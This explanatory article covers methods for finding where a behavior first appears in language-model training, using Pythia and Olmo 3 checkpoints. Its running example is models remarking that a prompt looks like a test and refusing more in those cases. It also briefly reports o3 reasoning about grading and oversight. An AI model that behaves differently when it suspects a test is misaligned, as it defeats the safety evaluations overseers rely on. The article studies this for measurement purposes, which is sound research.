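# Using model suites and training checkpoints to find where behaviors begin

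## What it means to ask where a behavior begins

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire their behavior over weeks or months of training, and researchers often want to know when in that process a particular behavior first appears. For example, they might ask when a model starts to remark, in its answer or in the reasoning before it, that a prompt looks like a test. This behavior has become a problem for people who test models for safety.

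The remark matters because a safety test is only useful if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in ordinary use. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) describes an earlier study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found such a remark in about 3 to 6 percent of responses to safety prompts. In those responses, the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Some of that gap may come from the prompts, since the ones that elicit the remark also tend to elicit refusals. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the remarks had become too common for the evaluator's tests to be reliable.

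"At what point" can be read in four ways. A researcher can ask how large a model has to be before it makes the remark, how much text it has to train on, which stage of later training introduces the remark, or how much reinforcement learning it takes. Each reading corresponds to a different axis, the quantity that varies between the compared models while everything else ideally stays the same. In this kind of work, a behavior is something a model does at a measurable rate on a fixed set of prompts. Its onset is the first point on a stated axis at which that rate exceeds a stated threshold under a stated measurement. Researchers look for the onset by repeating the same measurement at many points along the axis, which they call a sweep.

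### Parameters, tokens, compute and the order of training

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The adjustable numbers inside the function are its parameters, and a "7B model" has about seven billion of them. During training, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. At every training step, an optimizer adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss on a batch of text. Because this average covers everything in the batch, it shows little about any single behavior, so researchers test for behaviors directly in checkpoints, which are copies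 of the parameters saved at known steps.

Size and amount of text together determine most of the cost. A common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in training is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4. For example, the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a model suite, which is a set of models that a developer releases together and builds to differ in few, known respects. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, recommend leaving out the parameters that only translate tokens into numbers and back, which leaves 6.44 billion in the 6.9B model. That model trained on 300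 billion tokens, so its compute was 6 × 6.44 billion × 300 billion, or about 1.2 × 10²² operations.

The formula also shows why model size and amount of training text must be reported separately. Pythia's 1.4B model used about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations in its full training run. The 6.9B model passed that figure after about 56 billion tokens, less than a fifth of the way through its own run. Reporting only that a behavior begins at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations therefore doesn't distinguish a small model at the end of training from a larger one near the start.

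Training usually goes through the same stages in the same order. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a well-documented example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Next came midtraining, a short late stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material, deliberately including instructions and written-out reasoning. They then trained the models on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom them to long documents. The results were base models, which continue text but have not been trained to act as assistants.

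Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it attempts problems, and an automatic check, such as a test suite for code, scores its attempts. For the 32B model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9. Ettinger and colleagues later continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1. The order of the stages is a convention, and they also released RL-Zero models, for which they skipped SFT and DPO and applied RLVR directly to the base model.

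The compute formula fits reinforcement learning poorly, because much of the work there goes into generating attempts. Researchers mostly count reinforcement learning in steps.

### Four partial answers to the opening question

Researchers have looked for awareness of testing along all four axes, and the results do not line up.

Most of the evidence on model size concerns how well a model's internal activations separate test prompts from ordinary ones, which is related to the remark but distinct from it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) applied linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to the activations of 15 models from 0.27B to 70B and reported that this separation grows with size as a power law. It excluded the Qwen family, which did not follow the trend, because its training data was suspected of containing benchmark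 material. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen and sampled more sizes per family, and its results are hard to reconcile with a universal law. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.71 at 0.5B to 0.79 at 3B and then fell to 0.69 at 7B, while Gemma 2 declined from 0.76 at 2B to 0.59 at 27B.

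In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 models classify transcripts as tests or real use. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer did barely better than chance. Among larger models, a tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 0.07, and training a model to follow instructions raised it by between 0.05 and 0.17.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may still never mention it unprompted. Heidari and colleagues counted unprompted remarks, including weak or ambiguous ones, and found them in 3.2 percent of responses from Olmo 3 7B and 6.1 percent from the 32B model. But the rate for Qwen 3 was 5.4 percent at 8B and 5.3 percent at 32B, and the rate for the largest model they tried, a 49B Nemotron, was 0.2 percent. These figures don't reveal a model size at which such remarks begin, and the comparison included no models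 smaller than 7B.

The evidence on training text is clearer. Bharadwaj and Kirk tested five pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 on 444 safety prompts, with eight responses to each. Even at the last checkpoint, only about 1.2 percent of the reasoning passages contained the remark. Over the same checkpoints, the share of responses that followed the requested reasoning format rose from 0 to 68 percent. They had to take that format from the finished model because a base model has none of its own. The format is part of their elicitation, the way researchers get a model to show what it can do, and they caution that a different choice might give a different rate.

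The remark becomes more common at SFT. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that it rose sharply there, collapsed at DPO and rose again during RLVR. Heidari and colleagues found that in the 32B model it rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percent at SFT and kept rising, to 3.8 percent at DPO and 6.1 percent at the end. One team used harmful requests and the other used questions from an honesty benchmark, and they gave their automated judges different instructions. Either difference could explain why the results disagree about DPO. Because the results agree about SFT despite both differences, that finding is more convincing.

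Bharadwaj and Kirk measured ten checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B during reinforcement learning, between steps 50 and 2,300. The rate of the remark rose unevenly, going up about one and a half times on average across five benchmarks. The remark was present before this stage started, so the increase is growth in an existing behavior and doesn't change when it began.

### Which releases can answer which question

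Tracing where a behavior begins depends on what a developer makes public. An open-weight release contains the final parameters, while a fully open release also includes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model that performs about as well as theirs, has no public base model, so outside researchers cannot compare it with its earlier state.

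| Question | Open-weight release | Fully open release |
|---|---|---|
| At what size? | Yes, if several sizes are public, but their training may differ in undisclosed ways | Yes, within the available sizes, and anyone can check how their training differed |
| After how much training text? | No | Yes, as finely as the checkpoints allow |
| In which post-training stage? | Only base against finished model, if the base is public | Yes, if each stage has a checkpoint |
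| After how much reinforcement learning? | Only if two versions differ in nothing else | Yes, if checkpoints from that stage are public |

The undisclosed differences in the first row are confounds. A confound is a difference between the compared models, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. Full openness makes confounds easier to find but doesn't remove them.

It also doesn't guarantee that one model family will work for all four questions. Pythia has eight sizes and 154 checkpoints per model but stops at pretraining, while Olmo 3 covers every stage at only two sizes. Outsiders can sometimes make a missing checkpoint, though. For *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, cbai-eval-awareness re-ran the first 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning with the original data in the original order, saving the model every 25 steps to trace this same remark.

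### Reasons for locating an onset

One reason to look for the model size at which a behavior begins is to find the smallest model on which it can be studied, since smaller models take less compute. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 7B model at 7,700 tokens per second on each processor and their 32B model at 1,960, so the smaller model needed about a quarter of the processor time per token. They developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models of 7B or smaller and only then applied it to the 32B model. But a small model is useful for an experiment only if it shows the behavior under study. Ettinger and colleagues note that small models often score at chance on math, code and multiple-choice questions, and an experimenter who changes the training data of such a model will mostly see noise.

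Another reason to ask where a behavior begins is to find out what produced it. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, followed Olmo 3 7B Instruct through post-training and found that safety-related values increased during SFT and decreased during DPO. Once they had narrowed the search to a stage, they could look at its data. They predicted the changes in values fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.74) from the DPO dataset alone, without any training.

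Bharadwaj and Kirk did something similar for remarks about testing, using 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT responses, and 21 percent of them contained the remark. This kind of SFT is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the output of another, usually larger one, and the Olmo model probably picked up the remark this way. In the DPO data, 8 percent of the preferred responses and 1.6 percent of the rejected ones contained it. The model made the remark less often after DPO, although on its face this contrast should have taught it to do so more often. They suggest that the low absolute level in the preferred responses outweighed the contrast, which is plausible but untested. Another limitation is that they examined the datasets for the 7B model but ran their reinforcement learning sweep on the 32B model, for which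 Ettinger and colleagues released separate datasets.

The last reason to ask where a behavior begins is to know when to start testing for it. OpenAI reports that o3 and its newer models reasoned increasingly about how a task's grading or oversight worked as reinforcement learning for capabilities continued. A comment under the LessWrong post *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes OpenAI's explanation that in o3 the increase came before any safety training. A developer who ran the first alignment tests only after safety training would have no measurements from the period when this reasoning was increasing.

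### Reading onsets from a grid

The figures in this table are invented. They show the percentage of responses in which a model remarks that it is being tested, for three sizes of one imaginary model family at seven checkpoints. The threshold is set at 5 percent.

| Size | 1T tokens | 3T tokens | 6T tokens (base) | SFT | DPO | RLVR, 500 steps | RLVR, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
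| 1B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 32B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 7 | 11 | 19 |

The onset in size, the smallest model above the threshold, is 7B among the SFT models and 32B among the base models. The 32B model's onset in training text is between 3 and 6 trillion tokens, and there is no checkpoint in between to narrow the range. The 7B model has no onset in training text because it finishes pretraining at 2 percent, so its onset by stage is SFT.

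The 7B model then falls below the threshold at DPO and crosses it again between 500 and 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This gives it an onset on that axis too, and a researcher who had only the reinforcement learning checkpoints might well conclude that the behavior began there. The 32B model has no onset on that axis because it is already above the threshold, at 7 percent, when reinforcement learning starts. The 1B model never reaches 5 percent, but it is at 3 percent and rising, so it might with more steps. With a threshold of 10 percent, the 7B model would have no onset on any axis, and the 32B model's onset would move from pretraining to SFT.

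## When a behavior counts as present

In the invented grid, every percentage was exact and there was only one way to test for the behavior. In practice, an onset depends on six choices: the axis, the set of prompts, the metric that turns responses into a number, the threshold, the elicitation method, and how the researcher handles uncertainty. The prompts, metric and elicitation method have to stay the same at every tested point. The uncertainty is how far the onset might move if the researcher repeated the measurement with new samples or prompts.

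The onset of a behavior can depend, among other choices, on whether scale is measured by training compute or by model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models both rose clearly above chance on parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, at about 5 × 10²³ operations of training compute. But Gopher had 280 billion parameters at that point and Chinchilla had 70 billion, so the two onsets match in compute but differ fourfold in model size.

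*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses an unusually explicit onset rule. Linear probes were trained on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, one for every thousand steps, and the onset was the first checkpoint where average accuracy across the model's 16 layers reached 0.70. Probe accuracy isn't behavior, but it makes the effect of each measurement choice easy to see. The onset was step 1,000 for sentences that differed in one morally loaded word ("betrayed" against "greeted"), 2,000 for sentences with positive or negative adjectives, 5,000 for sentences whose moral meaning depended on context, and 6,000 for sentences with broken grammar. This order matches how well a classifier that uses only individual words can separate each set, so it partly reflects the sentences themselves.

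With a threshold of 0.80, the context and grammar sentences would have had no onset, because their accuracy leveled off near 0.77. Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the context test with four random splits of the same sentences into training and test sets, and found onsets at 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing metrics

Researchers have argued most about the choice of metric. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a set of arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. If dangerous abilities appear this way, tests on small models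 won't reveal them in advance. Wei and colleagues add that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed, and that better training data might lower it.

The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, so that its probability p of getting any one token right rises smoothly too. If an answer is L tokens long, every token has to be right, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p to the power L. For ten tokens:

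| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The middle column looks like an ability that appears suddenly and late, while the right-hand column falls steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but the predicted curves resemble the published ones.

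"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how performance is measured. On GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump became steady improvement when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. Under the original all-or-nothing score, even the smallest model scored above chance once there were more test questions. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

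"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes a family of small image networks whose error fell smoothly with size. When the researchers counted only images reconstructed with an error below a cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. An onset threshold can have the same effect, so a sharp crossing isn't evidence of a sharp change in the model.

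Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation because it didn't predict when the scores would rise.

Later work found that some of the jumps remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark, by the probability of the correct answer and by the Brier score. Performance stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that the MMLU jump still appeared with a continuous metric.

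*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) also gives a theoretical example, a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, whatever the metric. This shows that such tasks can exist, but not how many ordinary tasks are like it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that results from training runs with different random seeds can fall into two groups, so a gradual average may hide abrupt changes in individual runs. None of this contradicts Schaeffer and colleagues, who explicitly allow that some abilities may really appear abruptly. Their explanation works well for arithmetic but poorly for MMLU.

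For many safety-relevant behaviors, the yes-or-no metric is the one that matters, because a user either gets a refusal or doesn't. Researchers can also record a continuous measure, such as the probability the model assigns to the opening words of a refusal. If that probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model is getting closer to refusing, even though a few hundred samples would probably contain no refusals.

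### How many samples it takes to call a behavior absent

The extra test questions mattered in the GPT-3 experiment because a small test can miss a rare behavior. If a model shows a behavior in 1 percent of responses, the chance that 200 independent samples contain no example is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the rate when a test finds no hits. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest rate still compatible with zero hits at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Zero hits in 200 samples therefore means the rate is probably below 1.5 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 samples.

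When there are some hits, researchers usually report the uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in, say, 95 percent of repeated experiments. The calculation starts with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 42 to 58 percent.

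This approximation is poor for rates near zero, where the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, works better. Suppose a model remarks that it is being tested in 14 of 200 responses, or 7 percent. The Wilson interval runs from 4.2 to 11.4 percent, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model has passed a 5 percent threshold. The whole interval would lie above 5 percent only if there were at least 17 such responses.

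Sweeping across many checkpoints also makes it more likely that one will cross the threshold by luck. If 20 checkpoints all have a true rate of 3 percent and 200 independent samples are drawn from each, any one checkpoint has about a 4 percent chance of exceeding a 5 percent threshold, but the chance that at least one does is about 56 percent. A researcher who reports the first crossing would therefore report a false onset more often than not. Requiring the next checkpoint to exceed the threshold too, or collecting new samples around the apparent onset, removes most of these false alarms.

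These calculations assume independent samples, but repeated responses to one prompt are not independent. Suppose a model always remarks on being tested when given one prompt in 20, and never does for the rest. A test with 200 different prompts will almost certainly detect this behavior. A test with ten prompts and 20 responses to each also has 200 samples, but it will miss the behavior 60 percent of the time because none of the ten prompts will trigger it.

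If there are m responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt, n samples are worth about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 prompts, 20 responses each and a correlation of 0.5, 2,000 samples are worth about 190, and the true standard error is 3.2 times the one calculated by assuming independence. A correction of this size is realistic. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for a ratio of more than three in some cases.

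One remedy is to resample whole prompts, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. The procedure draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all of each prompt's responses, recalculates the rate, and repeats this many times to measure how much the rate varies. Adding prompts is usually a better use of a fixed budget than adding responses per prompt, because extra responses only reduce the noise in each prompt's rate, while extra prompts also reduce the risk that the set is unrepresentative.

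Comparisons between checkpoints can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest. If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, the researcher can average the per-prompt differences, so prompts that are hard for every model no longer add noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that this pairing, combined with averaging over repeated responses, can detect differences several times smaller. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* also recommends pairing, but advises against changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random responses are, just to reduce variance.

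### Controls, competence filters and judges

Even a precise rate can measure the wrong thing. A model that answers "yes" whenever someone asks whether a prompt is a test will identify every test correctly, but will also call every ordinary request a test. To detect this, the researcher adds a control condition, asking the model the same question about ordinary prompts, and looks at the difference between the two rates. Experiments that ask models to notice a change to their own activations likewise need trials with no change, since some models will claim to notice one anyway.

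Tests with planted hints also need controls. In a LessWrong post about Olmo 3, Dhoot put an incorrect answer in the metadata of exam questions and measured how often each checkpoint gave that answer. The base model did so in about one response in ten. Random guessing would produce about the same rate, because the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. Separating hint-following from guessing requires knowing how often the model picks the same wrong option without the hint.

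To guard against pure guessing, Dhoot ran each candidate question four times without the hint and kept it only if the model answered correctly at least twice, which left 100 questions. Without a competence filter like this, a model that can't do the task or follow the answer format may appear to lack the behavior, or even to hide it. Dhoot found that most of the base model's apparent concealment of the hint was a formatting problem, so filtering for correct answers isn't always enough.

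A filter can also let through questions the model can't reliably answer. A model that guesses among ten options has about a 5 percent chance of being right at least twice in four attempts. If the researcher searches thousands of questions to find 100 that a weak model can answer, the model will have guessed some of them correctly by luck. Running the selected questions again identifies most of these cases. The final set has to be the same at every checkpoint, because a separate filter for each one would change the prompts along with the model.

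The remaining check concerns the judge, which is usually another language model that reads each response and decides whether the behavior occurred. If a judge catches a fraction s of the real cases and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, the measured rate is

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

If 3.8 percent of responses show a behavior, a judge that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest will flag about 5 percent of all responses. A more lenient judge that catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 4 percent will flag about 7.3 percent. Changing judges halfway through a sweep could therefore create an apparent onset even if the true rate stayed the same. This may be part of why the two Olmo 3 studies disagreed about DPO.

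Using one judge with one rubric throughout removes this problem, but the judge's error rates can still vary between checkpoints, because early base models often produce repetitive or unfinished text that is harder to classify. Checking a sample of the judge's decisions by hand at several checkpoints, including the earliest, gives an estimate of s and f for each. These checks matter most when the behavior is rare. If the true rate is 0.5 percent and the judge wrongly flags 2 percent, about four in five of the reported cases will be mistakes.

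### Shown unprompted, shown on request, reachable by training

A behavior can have three different onsets, depending on how hard the researcher tries to bring it out. A model may show it unprompted, only when a prompt asks for it, or only after light fine-tuning, a short period of further training on relevant examples. For awareness of testing, the first is the model remarking unprompted that it is being tested, the second is recognizing a test when asked, and the third would be recognizing tests after training on a few hundred labeled transcripts.

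The fine-tuned onset usually comes earliest and the unprompted one latest, but post-training can change this order by teaching a model to decline requests for something it does spontaneously. The unprompted rate is closest to what ordinary users will encounter, while the other two give a better idea of what a determined user, or a developer's next round of training, could bring out. The claim "the 1B model doesn't do this" can therefore be true of the model's unprompted behavior but false under the other two measures.

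Snell and colleagues measured the gap between prompting and fine-tuning for ordinary abilities, using intermediate checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted a line that stays flat at chance level and then bends upward, and they took the bend as the onset instead of choosing a threshold. They plotted performance against pretraining loss because models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. On both MMLU and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, fine-tuning moved the bend to weaker checkpoints, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. An onset measured after fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret without the number of fine-tuning examples.

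Because that shift was regular, they could fine-tune only the 3B checkpoints, which were at or near chance when prompted, and extrapolate to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. On MMLU and GSM8K, models with about a quarter of the training compute needed for prompted ability were enough to predict where it would appear. On two other benchmarks, the prediction worked only from about half the compute. They leave open whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or speeds up learning that would have happened anyway, so for now "reachable by fine-tuning" is a safer description than "already present".

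### Giving every model the same task training

Fine-tuning can also make a comparison fairer, because some base models have already seen a great deal of material that resembles the test and others almost none. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 outscored older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Around that time, developers had begun to add instruction data to pretraining, or to choose data by how much it helped on such benchmarks.

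Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The gaps shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant. As a check, they gave this training only to older models and reproduced a gap of similar size, then removed it by training both groups.

Task training also moved the onset to lower compute. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the compute of Pythia 6.9B. After the models trained on 64,000 examples, the rise began at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia 410M. With more task training, scores followed a straight line against the logarithm of compute more closely, so small models better predicted the scores of large ones. A sweep of Pythia models could miss the behavior, because none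 of them beat chance on MMLU without the extra training. With it, they followed nearly the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

This helps explain the MMLU jump that continuous metrics had not removed. In the standard version of the exam, a model must choose the letter of one of four listed answers, so its score depends on both its knowledge and its ability to handle that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the text of each answer, the gap between old and new models nearly vanished, and scores rose more smoothly with compute. They also tried the letter format on ARC, a science exam on which old and new models had been level, and a 12-point gap appeared. Much of what looked like new knowledge at a certain scale was therefore test-taking skill, which a small model can learn from a modest amount of training.

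In a sweep, an onset can therefore reflect when a model learned the format of the test. A base model with instructions in its pretraining data may seem to acquire a behavior earlier than one without them, even if no other difference between the two matters to the behavior. Giving the models equal task training is one way to check for this, but *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that for reasoning tasks, the results depend heavily on the choice of fine-tuning dataset.

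It also suits abilities better than tendencies. Training every model on examples of refusal, for instance, would make them all refuse and erase the difference the researcher wanted to measure. For tendencies, the researcher can instead train each checkpoint on the same small set of harmless exchanges in the required format, with no examples of the behavior, and then run the test. If the onset moves to an earlier checkpoint, the original result depended at least partly on format.

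## What a controlled model family holds fixed

Giving every model the same task training corrects for one difference after the models already exist. The developer of a model suite can prevent many such differences before training starts. Biderman and colleagues set three requirements for a suite that researchers can use this way:

- Public access: anyone can download the models, and the models trained on public data.
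- Training provenance: intermediate checkpoints are available, every model saw the data in the same order, and a researcher can link each checkpoint to exactly the text it had seen by then.
- Consistency across scale: the sizes span several orders of magnitude and share the same design decisions.

Pythia's developers found no existing suite that met all three requirements. GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI family, had at least 30 checkpoints for every model, while BLOOM, a multilingual family, had 8 and Meta's OPT had 2. But GPT-Neo's models were trained on slightly different datasets in different orders, so a difference between two models might come from the training data rather than the size. The developers built Pythia to try to meet the requirements, and they accepted weaker models where that was necessary for consistency.

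### How Pythia is built

Pythia has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues trained one model of each size on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and another on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed.

Every training step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and every model trains for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints. One holds the random starting parameters (step 0), ten come at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 come at intervals of 1,000 steps. The early checkpoints are close together because a model changes fastest at the start.

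Because every Pythia model uses the same batch size, models of different sizes have seen the same number of tokens at any given step. At step 20,000, the 70M and 12B models have both seen the same 42 billion tokens in the same order. Developers normally use smaller batches for small models, and Pythia's were four to eight times the standard size for models under a billion parameters, but Biderman and colleagues saw no training problems as a result. They also used the same internal layout at all sizes, with two parts of each layer working in parallel, although other developers had advised against this for models below 6 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues expected the layout to hurt the smaller models, but these performed about as well as OPT models of the same size.

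Because the data order is known, researchers can ask questions about individual pieces of text. Biderman and colleagues tested whether a model memorizes late text more than early text. They prompted the 12B model with the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. The number of memorized sequences per batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, as expected if the rate of memorization were constant. Moving sensitive text to a different point in the run would therefore do little to prevent memorization. The same records let them relate a model's accuracy to how often the relevant terms had appeared in its training text, and repeat the end of a run with altered pronouns.

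The two copies of the Pile allow another comparison. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion tokens, so models trained on it begin a second pass through it at about step 99,000. The standard copy has 334 billion, so models trained on it never finish a first pass. If a behavior began just after step 99,000 only in the models trained on the deduplicated copy, the repeated data would be an obvious possible cause. Biderman and colleagues found no sign on ordinary benchmarks that the second pass did harm, and no clear benefit from removing duplicates.

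### What still changes with size

Pythia's models differ in more than their number of parameters. They also differ in shape, and the larger models were trained with a lower learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step.

| Size | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Width | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19M | 6 | 512 | 0.00100 |
| 160M | 85M | 12 | 768 | 0.00060 |
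| 410M | 302M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.00030 |
| 1.0B | 806M | 16 | 2,048 | 0.00030 |
| 1.4B | 1.21B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.00020 |
| 2.8B | 2.52B | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 6.44B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.00012 |
| 12B | 11.3B | 36 | 5,120 | 0.00012 |

The 410M and 1.0B models share a learning rate, as do the 6.9B and 12B models, but all other neighboring sizes have different rates. If a behavior first appears between two of those sizes, the change in learning rate could therefore be confounded with the change in size. Larger models are commonly trained with lower learning rates, and using one rate throughout would have created a different problem, since it would have suited some sizes much better than others.

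The 1.0B model is also shallower than the 410M model, with 16 layers instead of 24. A behavior that depends on depth, such as solving the retrieval task that needs a minimum number of layers, could appear at 410M, disappear at 1.0B and return at 1.4B. A researcher might mistake that pattern for noise. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers, so a difference between them is more likely to come from width.

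The second column matters when plotting results because embeddings, the parameters that translate tokens into numbers and back, make up almost three quarters of the smallest model and about 5 percent of the largest. The largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest going by their names, and about 600 times the size when embeddings are excluded.

The learning rate also changes during each run. After a short warm-up, it falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak by the last step. Halfway through, it is still about 55 percent of the peak. A 6.9B checkpoint at 150 billion tokens therefore differs from the model that a complete 150-billion-token run would have produced.

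Pythia has other limits besides its lack of post-training. Its models were trained mostly on English, and on about a twentieth as much text as Olmo 3 7B. Each size has only one run on each version of the data, so it's unclear how much of any difference between sizes is due to chance.

### Ten runs instead of one

A random seed is a number that determines a training run's starting parameters and the shuffling of its data. To measure how much the seed matters, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained Pythia models again with nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M). Including the original runs, there are ten runs per size and 50 in total. The 45 new runs have the same 154 checkpoints each, or about 7,000 altogether.

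The new runs use the standard Pile and the same settings as the originals. Each seed changes both the starting parameters and the contents of the batches. Even the sequences themselves differ between seeds, because the training code shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences. If two of these runs differ, comparing them therefore doesn't reveal which change caused the difference.

Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was mostly consistent across seeds. It began to improve at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, for every size and seed. At every size except 410M, it then fell somewhat between steps 10,000 and 100,000, a known weakness of very small models. The final checkpoint of a small Pythia model is not always its most capable, so a researcher who tests only that checkpoint could miss an ability the model had earlier.

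Individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues compared them using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means that two runs always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because all the runs were giving the same wrong default answer, and then settled near 0.5. On a four-option test where chance agreement is 25 percent, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to only about 62 percent of questions.

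If the same is true of behaviors such as refusal, two runs could cross an onset threshold at the same checkpoint while showing the behavior on different prompts. The onset would be reproducible, but an explanation based on one run's responses to particular prompts might not hold for the other.

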